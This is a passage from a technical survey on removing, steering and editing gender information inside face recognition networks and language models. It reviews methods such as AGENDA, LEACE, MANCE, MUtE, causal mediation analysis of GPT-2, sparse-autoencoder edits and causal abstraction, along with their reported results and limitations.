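3. Freeze the gender predictors. Train $M$ and the identity classifier to keep recognising people while pushing the gender predictions towards 50% male and 50% female.
4. Freeze $M$ and retrain one gender predictor on the new embeddings. Then alternate between stages 3 and 4, occasionally restarting all the gender predictors from scratch.

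In stage 3, the researchers minimise

$$L = L_{\text{identity}} + \lambda \max_k \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_k(\text{male}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_k(\text{female})\right],$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of the $k$-th gender predictor. Taking the maximum means that $M$ has to work against whichever predictor is furthest from 50/50. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding gender and less on recognising people.

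They applied this to ArcFace and to another network, Crystalface. The table shows how accurately a new linear classifier predicted gender, and what share of same-person pairs each system accepted while accepting one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Embedding | Gender accuracy | Male pairs accepted | Female pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, original | 76.0% | 92% | 90% |
| ArcFace, AGENDA | 64.0% | 90% | 89% |
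| Crystalface, original | 80.5% | 84% | 80% |
| Crystalface, AGENDA | 67.3% | 67% | 67% |

ArcFace lost little accuracy. Crystalface became equally accurate for men and women, but only by becoming less accurate for both. At a stricter threshold of one false match in a million, Crystalface's acceptance rates fell from 67% for men and 63% for women to 32% for both. ArcFace's acceptance rate at that threshold rose from 74% to 79% for women and fell from 82% to 81% for men.

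Some of the loss might come from halving the length of the embedding. But raising $\lambda$ also lowered recognition accuracy, so hiding gender probably contributes too. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues suggest that Crystalface lost more accuracy because the directions that carry most of its information about identity are also more strongly correlated with gender. They also tried a gentler method that removes only the principal components most correlated with gender, which were 8 of ArcFace's 512 components and 25 of Crystalface's. This had almost no effect on recognition, but accuracy at predicting gender fell only to 72.3% for ArcFace and 75.7% for Crystalface.

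The test doesn't measure the full loss in performance from removing gender, because the researchers compared men only with men and women only with women. Gender is most useful for telling a man from a woman, so removing it should make the people in mixed pairs harder to tell apart. The results also provide little evidence about non-linear traces of gender, because the final gender classifier was linear.

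### Damage to other information

Methods that remove gender from a hidden representation usually damage correlated information as well. This matters more when the goal is to measure gender's effect on the output than when it is only to hide gender, because the measured change also includes the effect of the damage.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that nullspace projection reduced some measures of gender stereotyping in word embeddings much more than their single projection did. On one association test, where zero means no bias, nullspace projection scored 0.008 and the single projection scored 0.173. They got the same improvement when they followed their single projection with several random ones, so the extra reduction came from removing directions in general rather than from removing gender more thoroughly.

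The damage can also spread across an image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying a bird. They made a copy of each picture without the cue. Then they ran the network on the original picture and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. In the early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the output. Beyond a median of 57–66% of the way through the network, depending on the classifier and the pictures, it no longer did. By then, information about the cue had spread to activations elsewhere in the picture.

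Wang and Lu claim that changing the activations at the cue's original location is no longer enough to remove its influence at that point, not that the influence is irreversible. They tested backgrounds and objects, not faces. If long hair behaves the same way, blanking out the activations around the hair in a late layer would leave much of its effect in place, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on hair.

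### When outputs grow further apart

Some researchers edit a language model's internal representations to make its decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) take this approach to reducing hiring bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. But an edit that makes the model's representations of men and women more similar doesn't necessarily make its outputs for them more similar.

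Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested this on language models that recommend films, books and games. They gave a model the same list of a user's favourites twice, changing only whether the prompt described the user as a woman or a man. They then measured how much the hidden activations and the two lists of ten recommendations differed between the prompts, scoring the difference between the lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

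Next they projected the gender direction out of the five layers most sensitive to gender. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the internal difference for film recommendations shrank by a factor of 7.8, but the difference between the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, with the difference between its lists rising from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books.

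The toy network $y = l$ shows how this is possible. A man and a woman with the same hair have equal outputs, and their hidden activations differ by $(1, 0)$, which has length 1. After mean projection, their activations differ by about $(0.26, -0.44)$, which has length 0.51. The internal difference is about half what it was, but the outputs now differ by 0.44. The projection makes the averages for men and women equal, and those averages include the difference in hair, so it overcorrects for two people who already have the same hair.

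This may not be what happened in the recommenders. Removing a direction from five layers could also make a language model's recommendations less stable, so that any small change in the prompt would alter the list. Projecting out random directions instead, as Elazar and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an auditor can't use the size of the internal difference as a substitute for checking the output.

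### MANCE and MUtE

Two methods from 2026 try to remove non-linear traces with less damage. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that real inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space of possible activations, so an edit that moves activations out of this region is likely to damage other information. MANCE trains a neural network to predict the concept and calculates which small change to each example's activations would most affect the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar real examples vary, and limits the step to a fraction of the distance to those examples. It repeats this procedure many times, retraining the predictor every eight rounds.

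They measured leakage by training a new neural network to predict the removed concept and calculating how many percentage points more accurate it was than always guessing the more common label. They also limited how much the edit could lower the accuracy of predicting a second, control concept. With a limit of one point, LEACE left an average leakage of 19.1 points across three concepts and 13 language models. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced the average to 1.5 points. Without its restriction to realistic directions, MANCE left 6–10 points and often did too much damage, which is good evidence that the restriction helps.

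Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove because the control concept, occupation, correlates strongly with gender. The strongest version of MANCE reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of the 13 models when the limit on lost occupation accuracy was one point, but in 12 when the limit was five points. Removing gender therefore still conflicts somewhat with preserving occupation.

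Avitan and colleagues also erased each of CelebA's 40 labels from the embeddings of a general-purpose image network. For "male", the five most correlated controls included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard. MANCE stayed within its damage limit for far more labels when the controls were weakly correlated with the erased label than when the correlation was strong. The researchers note that their leakage scores come from one kind of probe and don't guarantee that the information is gone. They also checked only the controls they had chosen, so other information may have been damaged.

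According to *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), perfectly removing gender requires the activations of men and women to have exactly the same distribution after the edit, not just the same average. The edit should also be reversible for anyone who knows the person's gender, so that everything else is preserved. MUtE therefore maps both genders to the same distribution, using a separate reversible transformation for each. It repeatedly rotates the activations and then adjusts the values along each axis according to where a person ranks within their own gender. A man at the 70th percentile of men ends up in roughly the same place as a woman at the 70th percentile of women. This is like matching a short-haired man with a long-haired woman because both have hair of typical length for their gender.

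The method has to predict a person's gender before it can choose a transformation, and a wrong prediction moves the activations in the wrong direction. Saillenfest tested the method on a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. The gap column shows how much the classifier's success at recognising each occupation differs between men and women.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gap between men and women |
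|---|---|---|
| No removal | 80.0% | 0.164 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 |

MUtE preserves much more of the information about occupations than FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods for non-linear removal, but leaves a larger gap. On a second task, where the concept was race and the texts were tweets, both earlier methods had higher accuracy and smaller gaps than MUtE.

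Saillenfest reports that after MUtE, new probes could predict gender no better than chance. Another result suggests that the removal was incomplete. If the edited activations were independent of gender, any classifier using only them would assign men and women to each occupation at the same rates. His measure of the difference in those rates fell from 0.572 to 0.391, not to zero. The occupation classifier may have used traces of gender that the probes did not detect.

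### What it means for gender to be absent

Removing gender for privacy only requires ensuring that nobody can recover the label from the edited activations. Measuring gender's effect by removing it also requires explaining what those activations represent, because the measurement compares the network's output with and without gender.

This comparison makes sense for a symptom such as a headache, because many patients don't have one and a description that doesn't mention it is an ordinary text. Toker and colleagues therefore tested LEACE only on symptoms and not on concepts such as gender.

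Even when the concept is a symptom such as headaches, LEACE moves the averages for patients with and without it to the average for all patients, not to the average for patients without it. If 30% of patients have headaches, that point is 30% of the way from the average patient without a headache to the average patient with one. This may be one reason LEACE estimated the effects of symptoms poorly in Toker and colleagues' tests. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method on the same texts.

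No face dataset contains photographs of people without gender, so there is no equivalent of the patients without headaches. Setting $s$ to 0 in the toy network gives everyone a male-typical face shape rather than removing gender, because 0 is the value for a male-typical face. If the designer had swapped the values for male and female, everyone would get a female-typical face shape instead. LEACE sets $s$ to 0.5, which no photograph in the toy population produces. The later layers of a real network may never have received such activations in training, so the output could reflect how they handle unusual input more than how they use gender.

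Some faces look androgynous, so a value between male and female can be realistic. But an androgynous face still has a perceived gender, which onlookers can rate near the middle of the scale. Comparing it with a feminine face measures the effect of looking less feminine, not the effect of having a gender at all. Most questions about discrimination involve comparing one gender with another. To answer them, an auditor has to move the activations from one gender's value to the other's instead of trying to remove gender from them.

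## Setting gender to another value inside the network

To move activations to the other gender's value, a researcher first needs to know that value. One way to find it is to run the network on two inputs. She copies a hidden unit's activation from the second run into the first, lets the later layers run as usual, and measures how the output changes. In the toy network $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, the output for a short-haired man is 0, and copying $s$ from a woman's run into his raises it to 0.5.

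Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) to find which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, respond to gender. They call a unit studied this way a mediator because it lies between the input and the output, as pregnancy lies between the pill and thrombosis in Pearl's example.

### A nurse and a man

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentence openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias, $y$, is the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the word that fits it. For this opening, GPT-2 gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is about 0.14.

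They then replaced "nurse" with "man". GPT-2 now gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so $y$ is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change,

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

(Without rounding the two ratios first, it would be about 94.)

In the general definitions of the effects, $u$ is the original sentence, "null" means leaving it unchanged, "set-gender" means replacing the profession, and $z$ is the activation of the unit under study. $E_u$ is an average over sentences.

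- total effect: $E_u\left[\dfrac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$
- natural direct effect: $E_u\left[\dfrac{y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$
- natural indirect effect: $E_u\left[\dfrac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$

For the indirect effect, the sentence still contains "nurse", but the unit has the activation it had for "man". For the direct effect, the sentence contains "man", but the unit keeps the activation it had for "nurse".

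The total effect can be large even without a stereotype. If GPT-2 gave "he" and "she" equal probability for a nurse, $y$ would start at 1, and replacing "nurse" with "man" would still give a total effect of 12.1, because "he" is the natural pronoun for a man. The stereotype makes the effect larger by lowering the starting value of $y$, which the new value is divided by. The replacement also removes the profession from the sentence, so activations copied from the "man" run differ from those for "nurse" in more than gender. Comparing a male nurse with a female nurse would avoid this problem.

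### How few units carry the effect

Vig and colleagues tested 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in an untrained copy with random weights. The trained model's average effect was larger for professions that people associate with women (129.4) than for those they associate with men (15.2).

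Copying every hidden unit at the profession's position must reproduce the total effect, because nothing else differs between the two runs. Copying about 4% of the units was enough to match it, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer.

When they copied one unit at a time and added up the indirect effects, the sum was 4.0, far below the joint effect of 112.3. They conclude that units amplify each other's effects. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios, though. Suppose ten units each raise $y$ by 60%, whatever the others do. Their separate effects add up to 6, but copying all ten multiplies $y$ by $1.6^{10} \approx 110$, an effect of about 109.

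They also studied attention heads, which combine information from different words. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and copied the weights that determine how much each head draws on each earlier word. In the small GPT-2, copying 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as copying all of them.

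For the heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. They add up exactly if copying a head changes $y$ by the same amount whether the rest of the run comes from "she" or from "he". Vig and colleagues plotted these two changes against each other for every head and sentence, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. Most individual heads have little effect, which limits how large any interactions can be, but the direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total when the researchers copied all the heads together.

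This isn't guaranteed in other networks. If the toy network computed $y = s \times l$, a short-haired man's output would rise only if his face shape and hair both changed, so the direct and indirect effects of replacing him with a long-haired woman would both be zero, as in Pearl's aspirin example.

The method is harder to apply to faces because photographs of two people differ almost everywhere, while two sentences can differ in only one word. The units or direction the researcher chooses to copy then entirely determine what the copy transfers.

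### Steering

Steering doesn't need a second run for each input. The researcher calculates one vector $v$ in advance, often the average activations of women minus those of men, and adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

She chooses the strength $\alpha$. In the toy network, $v$ is $(1, 0.6)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a short-haired man moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.6)$, and his output rises from 0 to 0.8. With $\alpha = 5$, he moves to $(5, 3)$ and his output is 4, although no photograph can produce an output above 1. Like the unrealistic averages that LEACE produces, the result of such a strong push may be weak evidence of how a real network treats ordinary faces.

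Even moderate steering can produce activations that no input would. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) tests several methods, including MiMiC, which transforms one group's activations so that their average and variance match the other group's. In the toy network, this is the same as adding $v$ once to every man's activations. Men's hair values become 0.6 and 1.6, which have the same average and variance as women's, but every real woman's value is 0 or 1.

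Adding the same vector to everyone also pushes people who are already at the target beyond it. A long-haired woman would move from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1.6)$. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, instead calculate how far each example has to move. They fit a linear model that predicts the property from the activations, $\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot h$. The smallest edit that brings the prediction to a chosen value $y^*$ is

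$$h' = h + \frac{y^* - \hat{y}}{\beta \cdot \beta}\,\beta.$$

They apply this after compressing and rescaling the activations. Suppose onlookers' ratings of femininity equal $s + l$, so $\beta$ is $(1, 1)$. Setting the rating to 2 moves the short-haired man to $(1, 1)$ and leaves the long-haired woman where she is.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on grammar. Some verbs lean towards "gave her a book" and others towards "gave a book to her", and a verb's lean affects which structure a language model rates as more likely in the next sentence. When they gave all 22 verbs the same lean, the differences between verbs largely disappeared, and when they reversed the leans, the pattern reversed. The same check would work for gender. An edit that sets everyone to the same value should remove any differences in output that depend on the edited direction.

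In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes a way to keep an edit from spreading to other properties. A researcher collects pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the concept and finds the few directions that account for most of the differences in activations within pairs. Before changing the activations along only those directions, she checks whether separate halves of the pairs give similar directions, and whether movement along them also tracks irrelevant properties, such as text length. If the checks fail, she should abandon the edit. Sood stresses that even if they pass, the result is the effect of a coordinate learned from one network and one set of pairs, not that of the human concept in general.

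### Steering a search engine

Where in the network a researcher steers can matter as much as how strongly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies search systems that turn queries and documents into embeddings and rank documents by how well the embeddings match. It uses documents in male, female and neutral versions, and 118 queries for which gender should be irrelevant.

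They first copied activations between versions of the same document and found that the difference in scores originated in the embeddings of the gendered words. In most of the five networks, the difference then reached the final score through a few attention heads in the last two layers.

They then steered at both places along the average difference between the male and female versions, with $\alpha$ from −5 to 5. At the late attention heads, $\alpha = 5$ favoured the female versions and $\alpha = -5$ favoured the male ones, as expected if the vector set gender. At the word embeddings, steering in either direction shrank the difference between the two versions towards zero.

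An edit that has the same result in both directions doesn't set gender to a chosen value. Chen and colleagues don't know whether it neutralises gender or adds noise. It might also be that a large vector added to both versions outweighs the small difference between them. An auditor who tried only positive values of $\alpha$ at the embeddings could have mistaken the shrinking gap for successful control.

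The late heads pose a different problem because they also respond to words that a document shares with the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document that mentions a "partner" has an advantage over one that mentions a "husband", regardless of how the system treats gender. A vector calculated from such documents may therefore change how the system matches words as well as how it responds to gender.

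### Feminine, masculine and neutral wording

Most of these methods assume that gender has two values. Vig and colleagues also replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effect was smaller and spread evenly over the layers, and they concluded that GPT-2 hadn't learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

Newer models have similar trouble. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for hidden units that respond much more to one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or neutral) than to the other two. Most were in the first few layers. They then had a model rewrite sentences in one form, such as feminine, while they switched off the units for the other two.

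For the larger of the two datasets, the table shows how many percentage points the shares of gendered and neutral words changed compared with the same request with nothing switched off.

| Model and requested form | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
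| Llama 3.1, feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Most of the changes were in the intended direction, but they were tiny. An increase of 0.17 points is about one extra feminine word in 600. Neutral wording was the hardest to produce. Across both datasets, the share of neutral words rose in only one of the four tests where neutral wording was the target.

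Human raters saw a clearer improvement. Two people judged 200 outputs, and the share with the requested gender rose from 85% to 99% according to one and from 87% to 94% according to the other. One rater found that the outputs preserved the meaning slightly more often than before, but the other found that the share preserving it fell from 93% to 86%.

The prompt already names the target gender, so the experiment measures how much the edit helps the model follow that instruction. It doesn't show that the units could set gender without the instruction.

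### Editing through sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective way to edit than single hidden units or steering vectors, which tend to mix gender with other concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations $x$ as a sum of features,

$$x \approx b + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m,$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, each $z_i$ is zero or positive, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), people find such features far easier to interpret than raw activations. To edit feature $i$, the researcher picks a new value $z_i'$ and adds $(z_i' - z_i)d_i$ to the original activations. This leaves the other features unchanged, along with whatever the sum failed to capture.

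The strength of an edit is a problem here too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, copied groups of features between sentences to change a language model's next word, such as from "himself" to "herself". The same activations can be written as slightly different sums of the same features, and each version gives a slightly different edit. To compare two edits fairly, a researcher has to make them equally strong, but "equally strong" could mean equally long vectors or equally large changes in the model's predictions.

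The results depended on how the edits were matched in strength. In a test on "is" and "are", the original edit switched the model's preference in 175 of 304 sentences. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled an alternative edit to the same overall length, 11 of those switches disappeared. When they rescaled it to have the same overall effect on the model's predictions, none disappeared. But for "himself" and "herself", the alternative came closest to the original when they matched the length separately at each word. That comparison covered only 24 cases, but it suggests that no single definition of equal strength works everywhere.

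### Editing face templates

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of four face recognition networks, using about 17 million face templates. Each autoencoder represents a template's 512 numbers using 8,192 possible features, about 32 of which are active for a typical face.

They match features to concepts as follows:

1. Describe the concept in words, along with its absence. For baldness, they used phrases such as "visible scalp" and "thick hair".
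2. Use CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a description, to select the 1,024 photographs that fit the concept best and the 1,024 that fit it worst.
3. For each feature, calculate its selectivity, which is the share of the first group that activates it minus the share of the second group. Keep the ten features with the highest values.
4. For each of these, take the 10,000 people whose photographs activate it most, and discard the feature unless CLIP finds the concept in at least 80% of them.

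The last step matters for concepts that correlate with gender. If the bald faces are nearly all men and the faces with thick hair are mostly women, a feature for "male" would have high selectivity for baldness. But most of the men who activate it strongly would have hair, so it would fail the last step. A feature for "bald man" would have high selectivity and also pass the last step, and the procedure has no way to separate baldness from maleness within it.

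To edit a template $x$ of length 1, Todorov and colleagues add the feature's direction, also scaled to length 1, and restore the template's length:

$$x'(\alpha) = \frac{x + \alpha\, \tilde d_n}{\lVert x + \alpha\, \tilde d_n \rVert}.$$

A decoder then turns the edited template into a picture, and CLIP scores the picture using phrases other than those used to select the feature. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the average baldness score rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the recognition network.

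They also tested whether edited templates still match the right person. They edited one template in each pair and kept the threshold at which the system had originally accepted 1% of pairs of different people. Before editing, the four networks wrongly rejected 0.20–0.33% of same-person pairs. After strong edits ($\alpha = 1$) with the most disruptive feature, they rejected 0.63–0.73%, an increase of at most 0.50 percentage points.

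This threshold is lenient. The tests of AGENDA accepted only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, and an edit might do more damage at a threshold that strict. The size of the edit also lowers similarity, regardless of what the feature means. If both templates in a pair are at right angles to the feature, editing one of them with $\alpha = 1$ divides their similarity by $\sqrt{2}$. Measuring how much a concept matters for matching would therefore require comparing its feature with others at the same strength. The test also leaves out false matches, which account for much of the difference in errors between women and men.

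Todorov and colleagues compare SCOUT with two image editors on four concepts: baldness, smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian appearance. Sex isn't one of them, although they mention it among the attributes that privacy methods try to hide. For two of the concepts, the table shows each method's largest average increase in CLIP's score and how similar the edited template then was to the original.

| Concept and method | Increase in score | Similarity to original |
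|---|---|---|
| Baldness, SCOUT | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Baldness, StyleCLIP | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Baldness, W+ Adapter | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| East Asian appearance, SCOUT | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| East Asian appearance, StyleCLIP | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| East Asian appearance, W+ Adapter | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Changing a person's apparent ethnic group had less effect than making them bald, and it reduced similarity more. The same might be true of gender, because it also helps to tell people apart.

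### Switching off gender features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, the best-known use of sparse features on gender. In its example, a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can succeed by learning gender alone. The test set has equal numbers of men and women in both professions. The researchers trace which sparse features influence the classifier, and a person inspects them and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the profession. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies, so they switched it off. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they judged it was probably about the profession.

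*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that an autoencoder specialised for the subject matter raised accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did about as well as SHIFT with fewer features and less computing time. After its edits, gender predictions were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

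SHIFT doesn't need examples that separate gender from profession, but a person has to judge what each feature means. This is easy for a feature that responds to pronouns but would be harder for one that responds to words about caring for others, since caring is both part of a nurse's job and a stereotype about women.

Unlike the erasure methods in the previous section, switching off a sparse feature doesn't require an average of male and female, because zero is the feature's usual value. Setting the feature for female words to zero makes a woman's biography resemble one without such words and leaves a man's unchanged. To turn a woman's biography into a man's, the researcher would also have to switch on the features for male words.

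Switching features off can remove too much. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* that features stand for "human and male" and "human and female", rather than "male" and "female" alone. Suppose the activations had only two axes, one for human traits such as hair and one for gender, and the two features pointed along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Removing both directions would leave nothing, whereas removing only the direction of their difference, $(0, 2)$, would remove just gender.

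Their method, called select-and-project, works this way on CLIP's image embeddings:

1. Find the 16 features (out of 16,384) whose values differ most between photographs labelled male and female.
2. Train a classifier to predict gender from these features, which gives each feature a weight, positive for one gender and negative for the other.
3. Add up the features' directions with these weights to get a single gender axis $v$. For this they use the directions that the autoencoder uses to detect features, not the ones it uses to rebuild the activations.
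4. Project $v$ out of each embedding, as in a single round of nullspace projection.

They tested it on CelebA photographs. Imbalance here measures how far the mix of men and women in the top 500 search results differs from the mix in the dataset. The hair score measures how well the embeddings still identify hair colour in the group where they do worst.

| Edit | Imbalance | Hair score |
|---|---|---|
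| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Switching off the 16 features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projecting out the 16 directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Select-and-project | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Select-and-project is the only edit that preserves information about hair colour, but it also leaves the most imbalance. The other two edits may achieve some of their extra balance by removing that information.

This method removes gender rather than setting it. A researcher could use the same axis to set gender by moving each embedding to the position of a typical man or woman along $v$, but Bărbălau and colleagues didn't test this. They also cite research showing that sparse autoencoders aren't built to handle steering vectors, so running a steering vector through an autoencoder doesn't reliably show which concepts the vector changes.

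Another way to separate gender from its correlates is to calculate the gender direction within each group. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a system for image generators with a different gender direction for each profession, because men or women dominate some professions in the training data.

### Turning an edit back into text or a picture

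Numbers alone don't reveal what else an edit has changed. One remedy is to look for an input that would have produced the edited activations. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues did this for short biographies. An encoder turns the text $s$ into a vector, an edit $f$ changes the vector, and another network searches for a text that fits the result:

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big).$$

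The search starts with a guess at the text. In each of 20 rounds, the network encodes the current guess, compares its vector with the edited one, and revises the text.

Five people read samples of the results and said whether each biography described a man or a woman.

| Edit | Perceived gender | Original texts | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | Male | 3% | 82% |
| MiMiC, male to female | Female | 10% | 86% |
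| LEACE, applied to women's biographies | Male | 11% | 66% |
| LEACE, applied to women's biographies | Female | 85% | 26% |

MiMiC usually changed the perceived gender as intended. After LEACE, which is meant to remove gender, readers took two thirds of the women's biographies to be about men and called only 8% unclear. English biographies nearly always contain "he" or "she", so a vector between the male and female averages still gets turned into a text with one or the other.

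The decoded texts also contain unintended changes. When MiMiC turned male doctors into women, "Dr." often became "Ms". When it turned women into men, words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common. A stronger version, which pushes the vectors further along the line between the group averages, added more stereotypes. In one example, it turned a male lawyer into a woman who practises family law, although the original biography didn't mention family law.

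Some of these changes come from the decoder, which alters numbers and places and rephrases sentences even without an edit. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues therefore also decoded the unedited vectors and looked for words whose frequency differed between the two sets of texts. This comparison removes changes that the decoder makes to every text, but it can't rule out that the decoder adds stereotypes of its own when a vector looks more feminine.

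The stereotyped texts were still useful as training data. A classifier trained on the original biographies recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, with an average gap of 14.3 percentage points. Adding the MiMiC texts to the training data reduced the gap to 12.1 points, and adding those from the stronger version reduced it to 10.6. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

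Todorov and colleagues decoded the same edited face templates with two separately trained decoders. For all four concepts in this test, the pictures from both decoders changed in the intended direction, though by different amounts, so the change is less likely to come from a quirk of one decoder. But both decoders could share side effects, such as adding a beard to any face that looks more masculine.

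An auditor could also run the decoded picture through the recognition network and compare the resulting template with the edited one. If the two are close, a realistic photograph can produce roughly the edited activations, and the auditor can inspect the picture for changes in hair, makeup or age. If they are far apart, either the decoder has failed or the edit has created a template that no photograph would produce.

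## Deciding which hidden variable stands for the concept

To set gender inside a network, a researcher first has to decide which activations stand for gender. If she edits a direction and the output changes, she knows the direction affects the output, but not that it stands for gender. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, since one effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. The rest of the network can also obscure a component's effect. When researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, more for some inputs than for others.

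An alignment map is the rule that connects activations to the values of a concept. For example, steering along the average difference between activations for women and men treats position along that direction as gender. An auditor who reports the result as the effect of gender relies on that map, whether or not she has checked it.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Researchers check an alignment map by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that it might be carrying out. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing its variables always has the same result as changing the matching activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the condition as

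$$\tau(\text{run}(N_i)) = \text{run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates its activations into values of the variables in the algorithm $A$, and $\omega$ translates $i$ into an intervention on $A$.

In one example, a network checks whether two numbers are the same. One hidden unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. Another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The map from these units to the concept gives "same" when the two units are equal. Neither unit represents sameness alone, because each can also be zero when the numbers differ.

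Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of units like this. Researchers therefore rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates with a reversible function $\phi$, and decide which coordinates stand for which variable. They then apply a swap test:

1. Run the network on two inputs and translate both sets of activations with $\phi$.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the second input into the first.
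3. Translate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the outputs match.

The share of swaps that match is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

In the rewritten toy network, $u_1 = s + l$, $u_2 = s - l$ and $y = 0.5u_1$. Suppose the algorithm adds 0.5 for a female-typical face shape and 0.5 for long hair, and the map defines face shape as $(u_1 + u_2)/2$ and hair as $(u_1 - u_2)/2$. A short-haired man then has the coordinates $(0, 0)$ and a long-haired woman has $(1, 1)$. Copying her face shape into his run gives $(1, 0)$, which translates back to $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 1$. The output is 0.5, which matches the algorithm. If the map used $u_1$ as face shape, copying it would raise the output to 1, so the map would fail.

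Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train $\phi$ to pass as many swap tests as possible, a method called distributed alignment search. They then measure its accuracy on new pairs of inputs. A flexible enough map might learn to pass the test regardless of what the network computes.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. (They consider only interventions that copy values from other runs, as in the swap test.)

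- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital photographs are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right outputs for the task that the algorithm solves.

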